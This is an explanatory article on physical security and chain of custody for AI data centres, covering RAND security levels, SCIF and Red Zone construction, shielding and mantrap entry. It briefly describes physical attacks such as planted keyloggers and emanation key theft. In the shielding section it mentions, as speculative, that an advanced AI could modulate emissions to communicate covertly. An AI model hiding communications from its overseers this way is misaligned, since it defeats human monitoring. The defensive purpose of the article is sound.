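# Physical access control and chain of custody for AI accelerators in data centres

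## What physical controls protect, and against whom

Physical access control means deciding who may come within reach of a machine, enforcing that decision with doors, locks and guards, and logging who came. Chain of custody is the unbroken, documented sequence of who held an item, where, when and in what condition. In a data centre that trains or runs artificial intelligence, the items that matter most are the accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs built for the heavy arithmetic of AI models, together with the modules that carry them. An operator needs both practices because a door log can show that a technician spent forty minutes in the room on Tuesday, but not that the module now in the machine is the one the factory shipped. Showing that requires a custody record, which lists every handover, location, inspection and change of state for one identified component.

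Physical access control and chain of custody are not new, but AI concentrates more value at a single site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing security standards, starts from the premise that sites training the most advanced models hold "an unprecedented concentration of value", because both the machines and the data stored on them are very expensive.

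### From the chip to the building

An accelerator is worth stealing for its hardware alone, but while it runs it also holds part of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accelerators that keep model weights in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory next to the processor.

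An operator can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the chip normally has to compute on them unencrypted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and the memory. It also notes that the threat models behind today's commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Vendors thus rely on the data-centre operator to keep attackers away from the chip.

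A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, switches and power equipment. In AI systems, one rack may work as a single computer because fast links connect the accelerators inside it, while a separate network connects the racks. Someone who opens a rack can therefore reach both the chips and the cables that carry the model's traffic. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of this management layer can cascade across a whole cluster, so access to one open rack can put the others at risk.

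The room also contains storage, which holds the complete model. Training runs save checkpoints so that the operator can restart after a failure, and these checkpoints are also portable copies of the model. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, considers the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving over a network are easier to notice and throttle. That advantage disappears if a thief carries the data out by hand, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

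Physical controls also protect the building itself, which holds the power, cooling, badge system, cameras, parts store, loading dock and rubbish. None of these is meant to contain weights, but RAND lists discarded storage devices as an easy and low-risk opportunity for an attacker. It also recalls that the thieves who took the financial data of 110 million Target customers got into the retailer's network through the heating and ventilation system. Power and cooling also matter because every accelerator in the building stops without them.

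### Four harms, and who would do them

A thief who wants to resell accelerators does not care what is on them. RAND cites a Chicago data centre where, in 2007, attackers broke in, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Encryption does nothing about this kind of loss. Walls, guards, checks on what leaves the building and regular stock counts do, and they also act on the employee who already has a reason to be carrying parts. (Accelerators are exposed on the lorry as well, before any of these walls surround them.)

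Unlike stealing hardware, copying weights or keys leaves nothing missing. The plausible attacker is someone with a legitimate reason to be in the room, or someone who appears to have one. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type, at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND notes that the service a person provides need not involve the sensitive system, because a cleaner's access to the room is enough. The relevant controls are least privilege (a person gets only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it), two-person integrity (nobody is alone with protected equipment) and a ban on bringing in phones and storage devices. For drives leaving the data centre, the control is sanitization, which makes the data on them infeasible to recover.

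A co-tenant, meaning another customer with equipment in the same building, may not need to touch the target hardware. Working electronics leak electrical, radio and acoustic signals, and RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to recover decryption keys from outside a room. Many experts think that nobody could leak a whole model this way, so the main concern is keys. At a hypothetical 100 bits a second, a 256-bit key would leak in under three seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years. Distance, shielding and a private room can reduce this risk, but a better lock on the rack doesn't.

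An attacker may also put altered hardware into a data centre instead of taking something out. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer cost $180 when RAND wrote its report. A technician could attach or swap a part during a repair, or a state intelligence service could do it earlier, at a supplier, and the data centre would then admit the altered hardware as a normal delivery. RAND cites press reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. The defences against tampering are the custody record, inspection, tamper-evident seals (numbered seals that show visible damage if someone has opened an enclosure) and attestation. Attestation is a signed statement from a device, made with a key held in its hardware, that proves its identity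 and reports the state of its firmware. It does not prove that nobody has soldered an extra component onto the board.

Sabotage aims to stop or spoil the work. A disgruntled employee could do it crudely. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the task force behind the SL5 draft, makes the case for taking state sabotage seriously in the talk *Security*. Once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, Thiergart argues, a lead of weeks could become permanent, giving rivals a strong incentive to damage each other's runs even if there is nothing left worth copying. Covert damage that only makes training underperform might go unnoticed for a long time. The argument rests on a forecast about automated research, and Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how long a sabotaged project would need to recover. Plant rooms, power feeds and cooling controls need the same access rules as the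 accelerators, and this conclusion depends little on Thiergart's argument.

Physical controls also cannot keep out the state in which a data centre operates. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the field now describes protection on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND defined five classes of attacker operation by the people, time and money involved, then defined security levels 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5) as the protection needed to stop each class. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

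| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | RAND's recommendations on physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Keep the weights mainly with standard cloud providers, whose data centres have guards |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guard the data centre; admit only authorised people; restrict and log visitors |
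| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | Put at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; sweep often for intruders (hourly, say) and routinely for unauthorised devices (monthly, say); hire testers to try the site's defences |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Cover every route with guards and digital systems, so that no person or pair gets in without further approval; log every entry on paper and digitally; ban phones, laptops and USB sticks in and near the protected area |
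| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Post several armed guards at all times; let nobody interact with the system alone; inspect every device frequently (weekly, say) for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |

A standard cloud provider's data centre already satisfies the guarding rule at SL2, so most AI companies only have to start work on physical security at SL3. At that level, RAND also wants the AI company or a high-end security firm to run physical security instead of the building's owner, which is awkward for companies that rent space. At SL4, the hardware needs at least a separate room, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide enough isolation.

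SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND names them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. This is a major gap for physical security because a technician with a valid badge is one of the people most likely to do harm. An operator worried about its own staff and contractors would need to look at SL3 and above.

The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND set aside the integrity and availability of models, and the scale has no level for stolen hardware. It calls for guards where weights are kept, so a site could do everything in the SL4 row and still lose a pallet of spare accelerators from a storeroom that has never held weights.

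RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to rate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company, on a scale where each point represents 20 percentage points of probability. As a rule, RAND introduces a defence at the lowest security level whose attacker has a better than 20 per cent chance of success. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They agreed fairly well about digital attacks, but their answers about physical ones varied widely. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The physical recommendations are therefore informed judgement, and RAND presents them as such. It does not describe the levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

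In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed, based on informal knowledge, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4.

### Which rules exist, and what force they have

NIST's SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision, is a general catalogue of security controls that includes a family for physical and environmental protection. US federal agencies have to apply it, while private operators adopt it by choice or because a contract obliges them to. NIST wrote it to suit almost any organisation, so many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, PE-3(8) calls for access control vestibules at locations the organisation chooses. These vestibules, commonly known as mantraps, are small spaces between two interlocked doors that admit only verified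 people. An operator can comply by installing one in front of the accelerators or in front of something much less important.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared SP 800-53 and other common standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, and concluded that the most widely used ones were not designed for AI training. It still considers many of the existing controls directly applicable, and most of the gaps it lists are digital, such as the lack of inspection points on the networks between accelerators. Its main criticism on the physical side is that, outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. The comparison covered only sites with a single owner and a single tenant, so it did not address threats from co-tenants. The Foundation recommends an overlay that keeps SP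 800-53 as the base and adds values and guidance for AI.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay of this kind. SP 800-53 leaves the location of mantraps blank, and the draft specifies every entry and exit of a Red Zone, its term for an area where staff may process or store protected information. The draft also adds integrity and availability to RAND's aim of confidentiality. It counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider but does not yet offer measures specific to it.

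The document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) with no legal force. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, and the Task Force expects it to change significantly. The draft deliberately covers only what takes years to arrange, such as construction and hardware procurement, because the Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. An operator that followed the whole draft would still need most of the controls in existing high-security government baselines.

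NIST published a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson give 25 September 2026 as the deadline for comments. Organisations outside government may use it voluntarily. Its scope is narrower than its title suggests. Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" as shorthand for the computing environment alone, and the four zones they describe (computing, storage, access and management) are functions of the system that need not be separate rooms. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to "a correlative initiative". NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the programme for a workshop on 22 and 23 July, does include supply chain, facility construction, and physical and personnel security among its topics.

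## Separating classified, sensitive and ordinary areas

A zone is a part of a site with its own rules about who may enter and what they may bring in or take out. Most data centres have ordinary areas, such as reception and the car park, and sensitive areas, such as the halls that hold accelerators. An operator that does secret work for a government also needs classified areas, where the government sets the rules.

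The architect has to draw the zones before construction, because the boundary of a strict zone cuts through walls, air ducts, cable routes, cooling pipes and power feeds. Moving these later is expensive, and retrofitting an old room can cost more than rebuilding it, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's briefing on secure government rooms in rented buildings. Much of the AI industry may face these costs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged that the AI data centres then under construction were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

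### What a SCIF requires

US intelligence agencies keep some material in compartments, and only people admitted to a compartment may see what is in it. They call this material Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), and a room or building approved to hold it is a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). The basic rule comes from ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Anyone who processes, stores, uses or discusses SCI must do so in an accredited SCIF.

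The head of an intelligence agency accredits the agency's SCIFs or delegates the job to one named Accrediting Official. If a site cannot meet a requirement, the agency head may grant a waiver for a documented mission need. The head may also delegate the power to grant waivers, but never to the Accrediting Official. Other agencies must be able to use any SCIF that has no waiver.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the building details. The perimeter includes the floor and ceiling, which must resist force and sound as well as the walls do. Builders finish each wall from the true floor to the true ceiling. Data halls often have cables under a raised floor and an air space above the ceiling tiles, so a partition that stopped at the raised floor or the tiles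 would leave a way under or over it.

The specification's standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-absorbing fill between them and sealant along the top and bottom. Sites that leave classified material out overnight ("open storage") and have no outer layers of security also need steel mesh or plywood inside the wall. A concrete vault needs reinforced walls, floor and ceiling at least eight inches thick.

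Any duct opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) needs steel bars or a grille, with an inspection hatch for checking them, unless the opening is less than six inches across in one direction. Metal pipes may need earthing or a non-conducting section so that they don't carry electrical signals out of the room. Electricity should enter at a single point. Pipes and cables that serve other areas may not pass through the SCIF unless the Accrediting Official approves a way to reduce the risk. This rule is hard to follow in a data centre, where a single cooling main often feeds several halls, which is a good reason to settle the zones before routing the pipes.

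A SCIF has one main entrance, and emergency exits that sound an alarm whenever they open. Windows must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms. An intrusion detection system covers the perimeter, and the time allowed for a response depends on how the occupants store their material:

- With closed storage, where everything goes into approved safes when people leave, responders have 15 minutes.
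- With open storage, they have 5 minutes, or 15 if the site has "security in depth", meaning outer layers that make it likelier that somebody detects an intruder before the SCIF itself. A fenced compound with controlled gates can count, and so can a building with its own access controls and alarms.

A wall only has to resist forced entry until responders arrive, so its strength and the response time should be set together. For open storage at some SCIFs abroad, the specification pairs a five-minute response with a wall that withstands forced entry for five minutes.

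The site's security manager should agree the security plans with the Accrediting Official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. The official then approves the concept, the construction security plan and the final design. Buyers of prefabricated data-centre modules should note the specification's warning that manufacturers' claims of ready-made SCIF compliance may not be accurate.

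Version 1.5.1 of the SCIF standards, from 2021, remains in force, though there has been confusion about which version applies. In October 2025 Stolley and colleagues described a major update, with radio shielding built into walls, ceilings and doors, and a requirement for defence contractors to produce upgrade plans by the end of that year. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a property firm's note to contractors, reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the planning requirement. A revision is still coming, and existing SCIFs will not be exempt from it. A designer who starts now has to meet version 1.5.1 but would be wise to leave space in the walls for shielding.

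### Red Zones, Black Zones and private secrets

The SL5 draft applies much of this to information that no government has classified. Thiergart and colleagues use ICD 705 as a template but replace classified information with the company's covered models and secrets, government clearance with the company's own vetting grade, and the government's accreditor with the company's chief security officer or the manager responsible for security at the site.

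Any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, which has no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling and has a mantrap at every entrance. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. A company can keep its ordinary servers and meeting rooms in a Black Zone in the same building, provided that no cable or radio link joins the two zones.

The Red Zone definition depends on network access, so it can also cover offices. If researchers in San Francisco can log in to the protected network from their desks, those desks belong in a Red Zone. This helps protect algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build better models, as well as the weights. RAND notes in a report on protecting these insights that they can leak through conversations and visible screens. An operator that secures only its accelerators could still lose them in an open-plan office.

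The draft sets alarm response times of 5 minutes for open storage and 15 for closed storage, but leaves out the longer time that SCIF rules allow for open storage with security in depth. Only the 5-minute limit is realistic for a data hall, which is open storage around the clock because operators can't lock a running cluster in a safe at the end of the day. In practice, meeting that limit requires guards on site, since few operators can count on the police to arrive that quickly.

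A Red Zone resembles a SCIF, but even one that met every requirement in the draft could not hold SCI until an intelligence agency accredited it. Classification is a government decision that places legal duties on everyone who handles the information. A company that puts its weights in a Red Zone has chosen to protect a commercial secret, and it enforces its rules mostly through employment terms and contracts. Under the technical specification, a government room that serves two secrecy regimes must meet the stricter requirement of the two. An operator that wants to run a commercial model and an agency's classified workload in the same hall should expect either to follow the agency's rules for the whole hall or to build a second one.

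The UK Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) is a notice for defence suppliers whose contracts require them to see or safeguard classified assets. The Security Aspects Letter specifies which parts of the work are classified and at what level, and standard security conditions in the contract set out the supplier's duties. A supplier that also trains its own models can use the letter to decide which rooms the ministry's rules govern, but it has to write its own rules for the other rooms.

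### Emanations, cables and shielded racks

Ordinary walls and doors do little to block the signals that leak from working electronics. TEMPEST is the government name for studying and containing these signals. The usual measures are conductive shielding in the walls, filters on the power supply, optical fibre in place of copper, and distance.

In government projects, a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, who is a government employee, reviews the plans and gives final direction on countermeasures against leaking signals, according to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). Under version 1.5.1 of the specification, this specialist directs the use of radio shielding in a SCIF that processes information electronically if signals would still be too strong at the edge of the surrounding space that its occupants can inspect. A remote building in the middle of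 a large fenced campus may therefore need less shielding than a room in a city office block.

Thiergart and colleagues require countermeasures in every Red Zone, including shielding, dedicated power conditioning and a ban on wireless devices. They propose three substitutions, but none replaces the TEMPEST specialist, who tells a SCIF's builder how much shielding is enough. They also list the classification of Red Zones for TEMPEST purposes as an open question. A company that followed the draft today would have to buy shielding without that specialist's guidance. It could hire an experienced consultant, but the consultant would lack the classified threat information that the government specialist uses.

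Cables need protection where they leave the zone. A protected distribution system runs the cable through hardened conduit, or through a carrier with an alarm, so that nobody can reach the line unnoticed. SCIF rules require one only for unencrypted traffic. The draft requires one for all traffic that leaves the Red Zone from a Weight Enclave, even if the traffic is encrypted. Weight Enclaves are the isolated parts of the protected network where systems work directly on the weights. Longer conduit takes more work to inspect, so placing zones that exchange a lot of data next to each other reduces inspection work.

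The draft also confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and limits how much data can leave over the network. Larger transfers must leave on encrypted drives carried by hand. This prevents a thief from extracting the weights over the network, but it also means people will repeatedly carry small, extremely valuable drives across the zone boundary. The zone plan should give these drives a single exit where staff can log and check them.

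For racks in Weight Enclaves that process covered models, the draft adds a second layer of shielding, around the rack itself. It takes the level from a US National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106, which it gives as 100 decibels (dB) from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The decibel scale is logarithmic:

attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (power inside ÷ power outside)

At 100 dB the logarithm is 10, so the shield cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10¹⁰, or ten billion. One watt inside the rack becomes a tenth of a nanowatt outside. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the shield has the same effect as moving a listener 100,000 times farther away, from 10 metres to 1,000 kilometres.

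A shielded rack has to stay tightly closed to contain electromagnetic emissions. At 10 GHz the waves are only three centimetres long, so a worn door seal, a badly fitted vent or one unfiltered cable can let them out. The rack still needs openings for power, coolant and data, and the shielding stops working whenever a technician opens the door.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether 100 dB of shielding is necessary or a lower specification would do. A rack with 60 dB would still cut the power of emissions by a factor of a million, and if the room is also shielded, the decibels of the two layers roughly add up. They favour shielding the rack as well partly because it backs up the room's shielding and partly because it separates systems within the room. They also suggest that an advanced AI model could modulate a machine's emissions to communicate covertly. That possibility is speculative,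 and the ordinary concern that a state could pick up cryptographic keys is a stronger reason to pay for the shielding.

### Separation by rack, room or building

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how separate a Weight Enclave should be from everything else. Their draft reproduces NIST's general guidance on dividing up a system, which ranges from separate racks in one room to separate rooms to separate locations. In practice, these options differ in what the separated parts still share.

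| Separation | What the operator gains | What the two sides usually still share |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | A separate lock, and radio shielding if the rack has it | The room's power distribution, cooling and fire suppression; every technician and cleaner who walks the aisle |
| Room | Separate walls, alarms and list of authorised people | The building's power and cooling plant and often its fire system; guards, maintenance staff and the loading dock |
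| Building | A separate entrance, and the option of separate plant and guards | The site's grid connection and water supply; the outer fence, site guards and maintenance contractors |

If a protected hall shares its cooling with an ordinary one, the protected hall's access rules have to cover the plant room too. An operator that cannot arrange this should give the protected hall its own cooling loop. The same applies to shared switchgear.

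Fire suppression is harder to separate because the law puts safety first. An alarm in an ordinary hall may empty the protected hall too, and firefighters will go in without vetting. A security manager cannot forbid this, but can arrange separate detection and suppression where the fire code allows it, write down who watches the exits during an evacuation, and have somebody inspect the room before work resumes.

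Operators can easily overlook staff when separating zones, because floor plans don't show people. A maintenance engineer who looks after the whole building has access to every zone, despite the walls between them. To prevent this, the operator also has to divide the work by zone.

Separate racks only make sense if everyone who enters the room is equally trusted, for instance when one company wants to keep two projects apart. A separate room is a more reasonable minimum for valuable weights, and RAND's 2024 study also recommends at least a separate room at SL4. A separate building is mainly worth its price to an operator that fears sabotage, and only if its power and cooling are separate too.

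### Colocation

In colocation, a landlord provides the building, power, cooling and guards, and tenants install their own equipment. Several tenants often share a hall, each keeping its racks in locked cabinets or a wire cage. This suits ordinary servers but conflicts with almost everything a Red Zone needs. A cage is not a continuous wall, and it doesn't block sight or sound. Pipes and cables for other customers run over and under it. The landlord's technicians need to enter the cage, and the tenant doesn't choose who rents the next one.

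Shielded racks would block radio signals, but they would not meet the draft's requirement for walls, floor and ceiling around the zone, because a row of cabinets in a shared hall has none of its own. A tenant that wants a Red Zone, or a government customer that wants a SCIF, has to rent at least an entire room. Even then, the utilities that cross the room remain a problem unless the landlord can reroute them.

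SCIF rules contain useful precedents for sharing a building. The technical specification calls it critical to identify the building's other occupants and its neighbours. If the SCIF relies on someone else's fence or lobby controls as an outer layer of security, it needs a formal agreement with whoever runs them. Where one government body uses another's SCIF, ODNI's accreditation standard has the tenant accept the sponsor's accreditation and normally pay for any modifications it needs.

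A commercial tenant has to get all of this into the lease. Stolley and colleagues advise both sides to state who maintains the secure room, who pays for later upgrades, who is liable for a security breach, and when the tenant may leave if the landlord cannot complete a required upgrade. They also point out that nobody can renovate a SCIF while people are working in it, so the tenant needs temporary space. Office staff can move to rented desks, but a cluster would require shutting down or moving thousands of accelerators, with a custody record for each. AI tenants should also ask for notice before the landlord lets the adjoining space, and for the right to approve work on shared plant. The landlord may well refuse, in which case the building is unsuitable.

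### RAND's secure inference data centre

Limiting what the machines in a strict zone do can make the zone more affordable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility that only runs finished models ("inference") and does not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions and links them with data diodes, hardware that physically carries data in one direction only. It also uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified, on the rules for exchanging data across partitions.

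The diode has no return path for an attacker to open, whereas a firewall is software that an attacker can take over and reconfigure to let different traffic through. An inference service must still send out its answers, so it needs at least one outward path, and the protection of the weights depends on how tightly the operator controls what can leave by it. Defence and intelligence organisations have long used this kind of technology to move data between areas of differing security, as Digital Watch notes in *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, a report on recent advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

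Physical access, outside connections and software changes are all restricted. These limits support each other. A machine whose software never changes needs fewer visits, so there are fewer to escort and log. However, the limits also make hardware harder to service. When an accelerator fails in an ordinary hall, a technician swaps it the same day. In a facility with these restrictions, it may make more sense to leave the dead module in place, run on spare capacity and replace a batch at a planned visit. Inference tolerates this quite well because other machines can take over the requests, but a large training run does not, because it needs thousands of accelerators to work in step.

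RAND accepts that the constraints limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators can build such a facility today with proven technologies. This claim covers a much narrower range of uses than RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach for the time being, so it doesn't reverse that view. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so there is no working example yet to support the claim.

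### Cost, and who certifies the zone

Cushman & Wakefield says that planning, building and accrediting a space to this standard takes 12 to 24 months or longer, while Stolley and colleagues give 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone. Both firms earn money from clients who take secure space seriously, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate the delay by much. A private company that certifies itself could avoid the wait for government accreditation, but would still have to build the room.

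Even for intelligence agencies, ODNI's physical standard calls for only an acceptable level of risk "within acceptable cost". Thiergart and colleagues similarly let a company choose a subset of the ICD 705 rules, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the loss of research ideas.

Some measures protect against more threats than others. Continuous walls, controlled openings, alarms and a quick response help against theft, sabotage and tampering. A shielded rack helps against one route of attack, which only capable adversaries use, and it slows every repair. An operator with a limited budget should therefore buy the perimeter first and separate power and cooling next, leaving space and structural capacity to add shielded racks later if needed. Soundproofing matters much more in an office where people discuss research than in a hall where they can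 hardly hear each other. The draft requires it in both, whereas the SCIF specification has no acoustic requirement for closed-storage rooms where nobody holds sensitive discussions.

The weakest part of the scheme is the final accreditation. In the government's system, the site security manager carries out the requirements and an Accrediting Official from outside the project judges the result. The draft would allow the site security manager to be the accreditor, so the same person could carry out the requirements and judge the result. A chief security officer is slightly more independent, but still works for a company that loses money every day the hall stands empty. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Customers, insurers and other laboratories also have little reason to rely on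 a self-issued certificate, whereas agencies accept each other's SCIFs.

A company can reduce the problem without the government by keeping the accreditor separate from the people who build and run the site, just as ICD 705 does not leave waivers to the Accrediting Official, and by hiring an outside assessor to review the design before construction. In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes a more ambitious approach. The operator would link attestations from the hardware with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, and show the resulting proofs to third parties, who could then check the state of the site without taking the company's word for it.

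Cameras and attestations, however, cannot show what is inside a wall. Once the plasterboard is up, nobody can easily tell whether the builders fixed the steel mesh to every stud or left a gap behind a duct. SCIF builders therefore inspect the work during construction and record how they fastened the mesh. A private operator can do the same for very little money, with dated photographs and an independent inspector on site before each wall is closed.

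## Controlling the way from the gate to the rack

A technician coming to replace a failed accelerator may have to pass six barriers: the site perimeter, the lobby, a mantrap, the data hall door, a cage and the rack door. Each involves a different check and leaves gaps that the next one covers.

The perimeter fence slows intruders and steers everyone else towards a gate, where guards and cameras can see them. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* lists an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and round-the-clock patrols. At the gate, a guard can check that the technician's van is on the day's list, and should check any passengers too, but can't tell whether every item in the toolbox is really a tool. A second vehicle may also try to follow the van in. Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, describes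 Google's rule against this, which requires a gate or door to close before the next vehicle or person can badge in.

In the lobby, a receptionist compares the technician's face with an identity document and looks up the appointment. These checks show who the visitor is and that somebody expects them, but not that the rack needs a repair. Machines can take over some of this work. The *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, points out that nobody can distract, persuade or threaten an automatic system. An automatic system still needs people to deal with visitors, deliveries, breakdowns and emergencies, so the lobby needs staff even if every door beyond it is automatic.

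### How a mantrap works

The mantrap is meant to stop two kinds of unauthorised entry. In tailgating, someone follows an authorised person through a door without that person noticing. In piggybacking, the authorised person knows, and may be holding the door out of politeness. An ordinary door with a badge reader stops neither, because the reader unlocks the door but doesn't limit how many people walk through.

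The mantraps that Thiergart and colleagues require at every Red Zone entry and exit must also have sensors against tailgating and multi-factor authentication, which means at least two different kinds of proof of identity. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. Both doors start closed and locked. The technician presents a badge, and the outer door unlocks. The reader at the inner door now stops working until the outer door has closed and relocked, as iDigHardware (2025), a website about door hardware, explains.
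2. The technician steps inside and the outer door closes. A switch on the door frame signals to the controller that the door is shut.
3. Sensors, or a guard, check that only one person is in the vestibule.
4. The technician gives a second proof of identity, such as an iris scan. Security Magazine also places this step after the occupancy check. The order makes sense because the system then knows that the eye belongs to the only person who can walk through.
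5. The inner door unlocks. It has to close and relock behind the technician before the next person can start.
6. If a check fails, the inner door stays locked and the technician goes back out through the outer door. The display should say only that entry failed. NPSA advises against messages that reveal which check went wrong, since they would tell a thief that a stolen card still works.
7. In an emergency, a release button inside the vestibule lets the occupant out. The fire alarm also unlocks the doors.

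A guard should come each time someone uses the release button, and should check who is in the vestibule and on either side of it before putting it back into service. USACE's *Electronic Security Systems (ESS)* (2016), a guide specification for US military buildings, includes a camera, an intercom and voice prompts among the parts of an entry booth. With these, a guard can resolve most refusals without walking to the door.

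A separate interlock controller, rather than the badge system, should keep one door shut while the other is open. A manufacturer interviewed in Locksmith Ledger's *Mantraps* says the most reliable installations work this way. The manufacturer sells such controllers, but the advice is sound because a fault or intrusion in the networked badge system is then less likely to open both doors at once. *Mantraps* also describes its author's experience fitting mantraps to NATO rooms sealed against radio waves, where having both doors ajar would have been a security breach. In a shielded Red Zone, the mantrap likewise protects the shielding as well as the entrance.

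Mantraps complicate two-person integrity, which the draft also requires in Red Zones. If the vestibule admits one person at a time, the first of a pair is alone in the zone until the second comes through. The operator can have somebody already inside meet them, or have the mantrap open onto a small lobby with a second door that unlocks only when both have arrived.

### Choosing the checks

The identity checks establish who is there, and the occupancy checks establish how many people are there. A mantrap needs both.

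| Check | What it establishes | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | The person holds a card that the system accepts | People lose cards and lend them |
| PIN | The person knows a code | Bystanders can see it, and colleagues share it |
| Biometric | A finger, hand or eye is close enough to a stored template | It sometimes rejects the right person and occasionally accepts the wrong one |
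| Weight | The load on the floor is within a set limit | Tools, heavy clothing and wheelchairs confuse it |
| Optical | The shapes in the vestibule look like one person | Large bags and poor calibration confuse it |
| Guard | A trained person sees one visitor and recognises anything odd | Guards get tired, and colleagues can talk them round |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), its design criteria for military buildings, rates a PIN on its own as weak. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible codes, and a casual observer can steal it, although keypads that rearrange their numbers for each user make this harder. According to the document, contactless card readers cannot provide high assurance by themselves. It reserves the combination of card, PIN and biometric for places that need very high confidence.

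For biometrics, the Department prefers verification to identification. Verification uses the badge to select one template for comparison, whereas identification searches all the templates for a match and is usually slower. False rejections are likely to cause more daily trouble than false acceptances. At a hypothetical false rejection rate of 1 per cent, the system would wrongly refuse about one person in a shift of 120 every morning. That is manageable, but staff need a proper procedure for these refusals so that they do not improvise their own.

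Weight checks are poorly suited to technicians, who carry tools. A limit loose enough for a heavy person with a toolbox might also let through two light people without one. In one revolving door from Boon Edam (2025), a manufacturer of security entrances, the weight system works only on the way in, while the optical system works in both directions. For an accelerator hall, a sensible combination is a badge, a biometric and an optical occupancy check, with a guard on the intercom for exceptions. Sending tools and spare parts by a different route makes the occupancy check more reliable.

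### Queues and propped doors

All of these steps take time, and a mantrap handles only one person at once. If everyone arrives together:

time to clear the queue = people × seconds per person ÷ number of vestibules

If each passage takes 20 seconds, a shift of 120 people using two vestibules in parallel needs 120 × 20 ÷ 2 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, to get through, which is irritating but tolerable.

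Waits are much longer while contractors are fitting out the building. Getting 1,500 workers through four vestibules would take 1,500 × 20 ÷ 4 = 7,500 seconds, a little over two hours. The average worker would wait about an hour, so the contractor would pay for more than 1,500 hours of queueing every morning, not counting re-entry after lunch. Admitting them all in half an hour would take 17 vestibules.

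Entry controls can lapse without anyone having bad intentions. When work is late, a foreman asks the guard to wave a crew through just this once, or somebody wedges a door open while the electricians carry in their ladders. The people in the queue all look legitimate, and everyone can see that keeping the door shut costs money. After a week the exception has become routine, and a stranger in a hard hat can walk in with everyone else. The signs are door-open alarms that cluster around shift changes and halls that contain more people than the badge readers have admitted.

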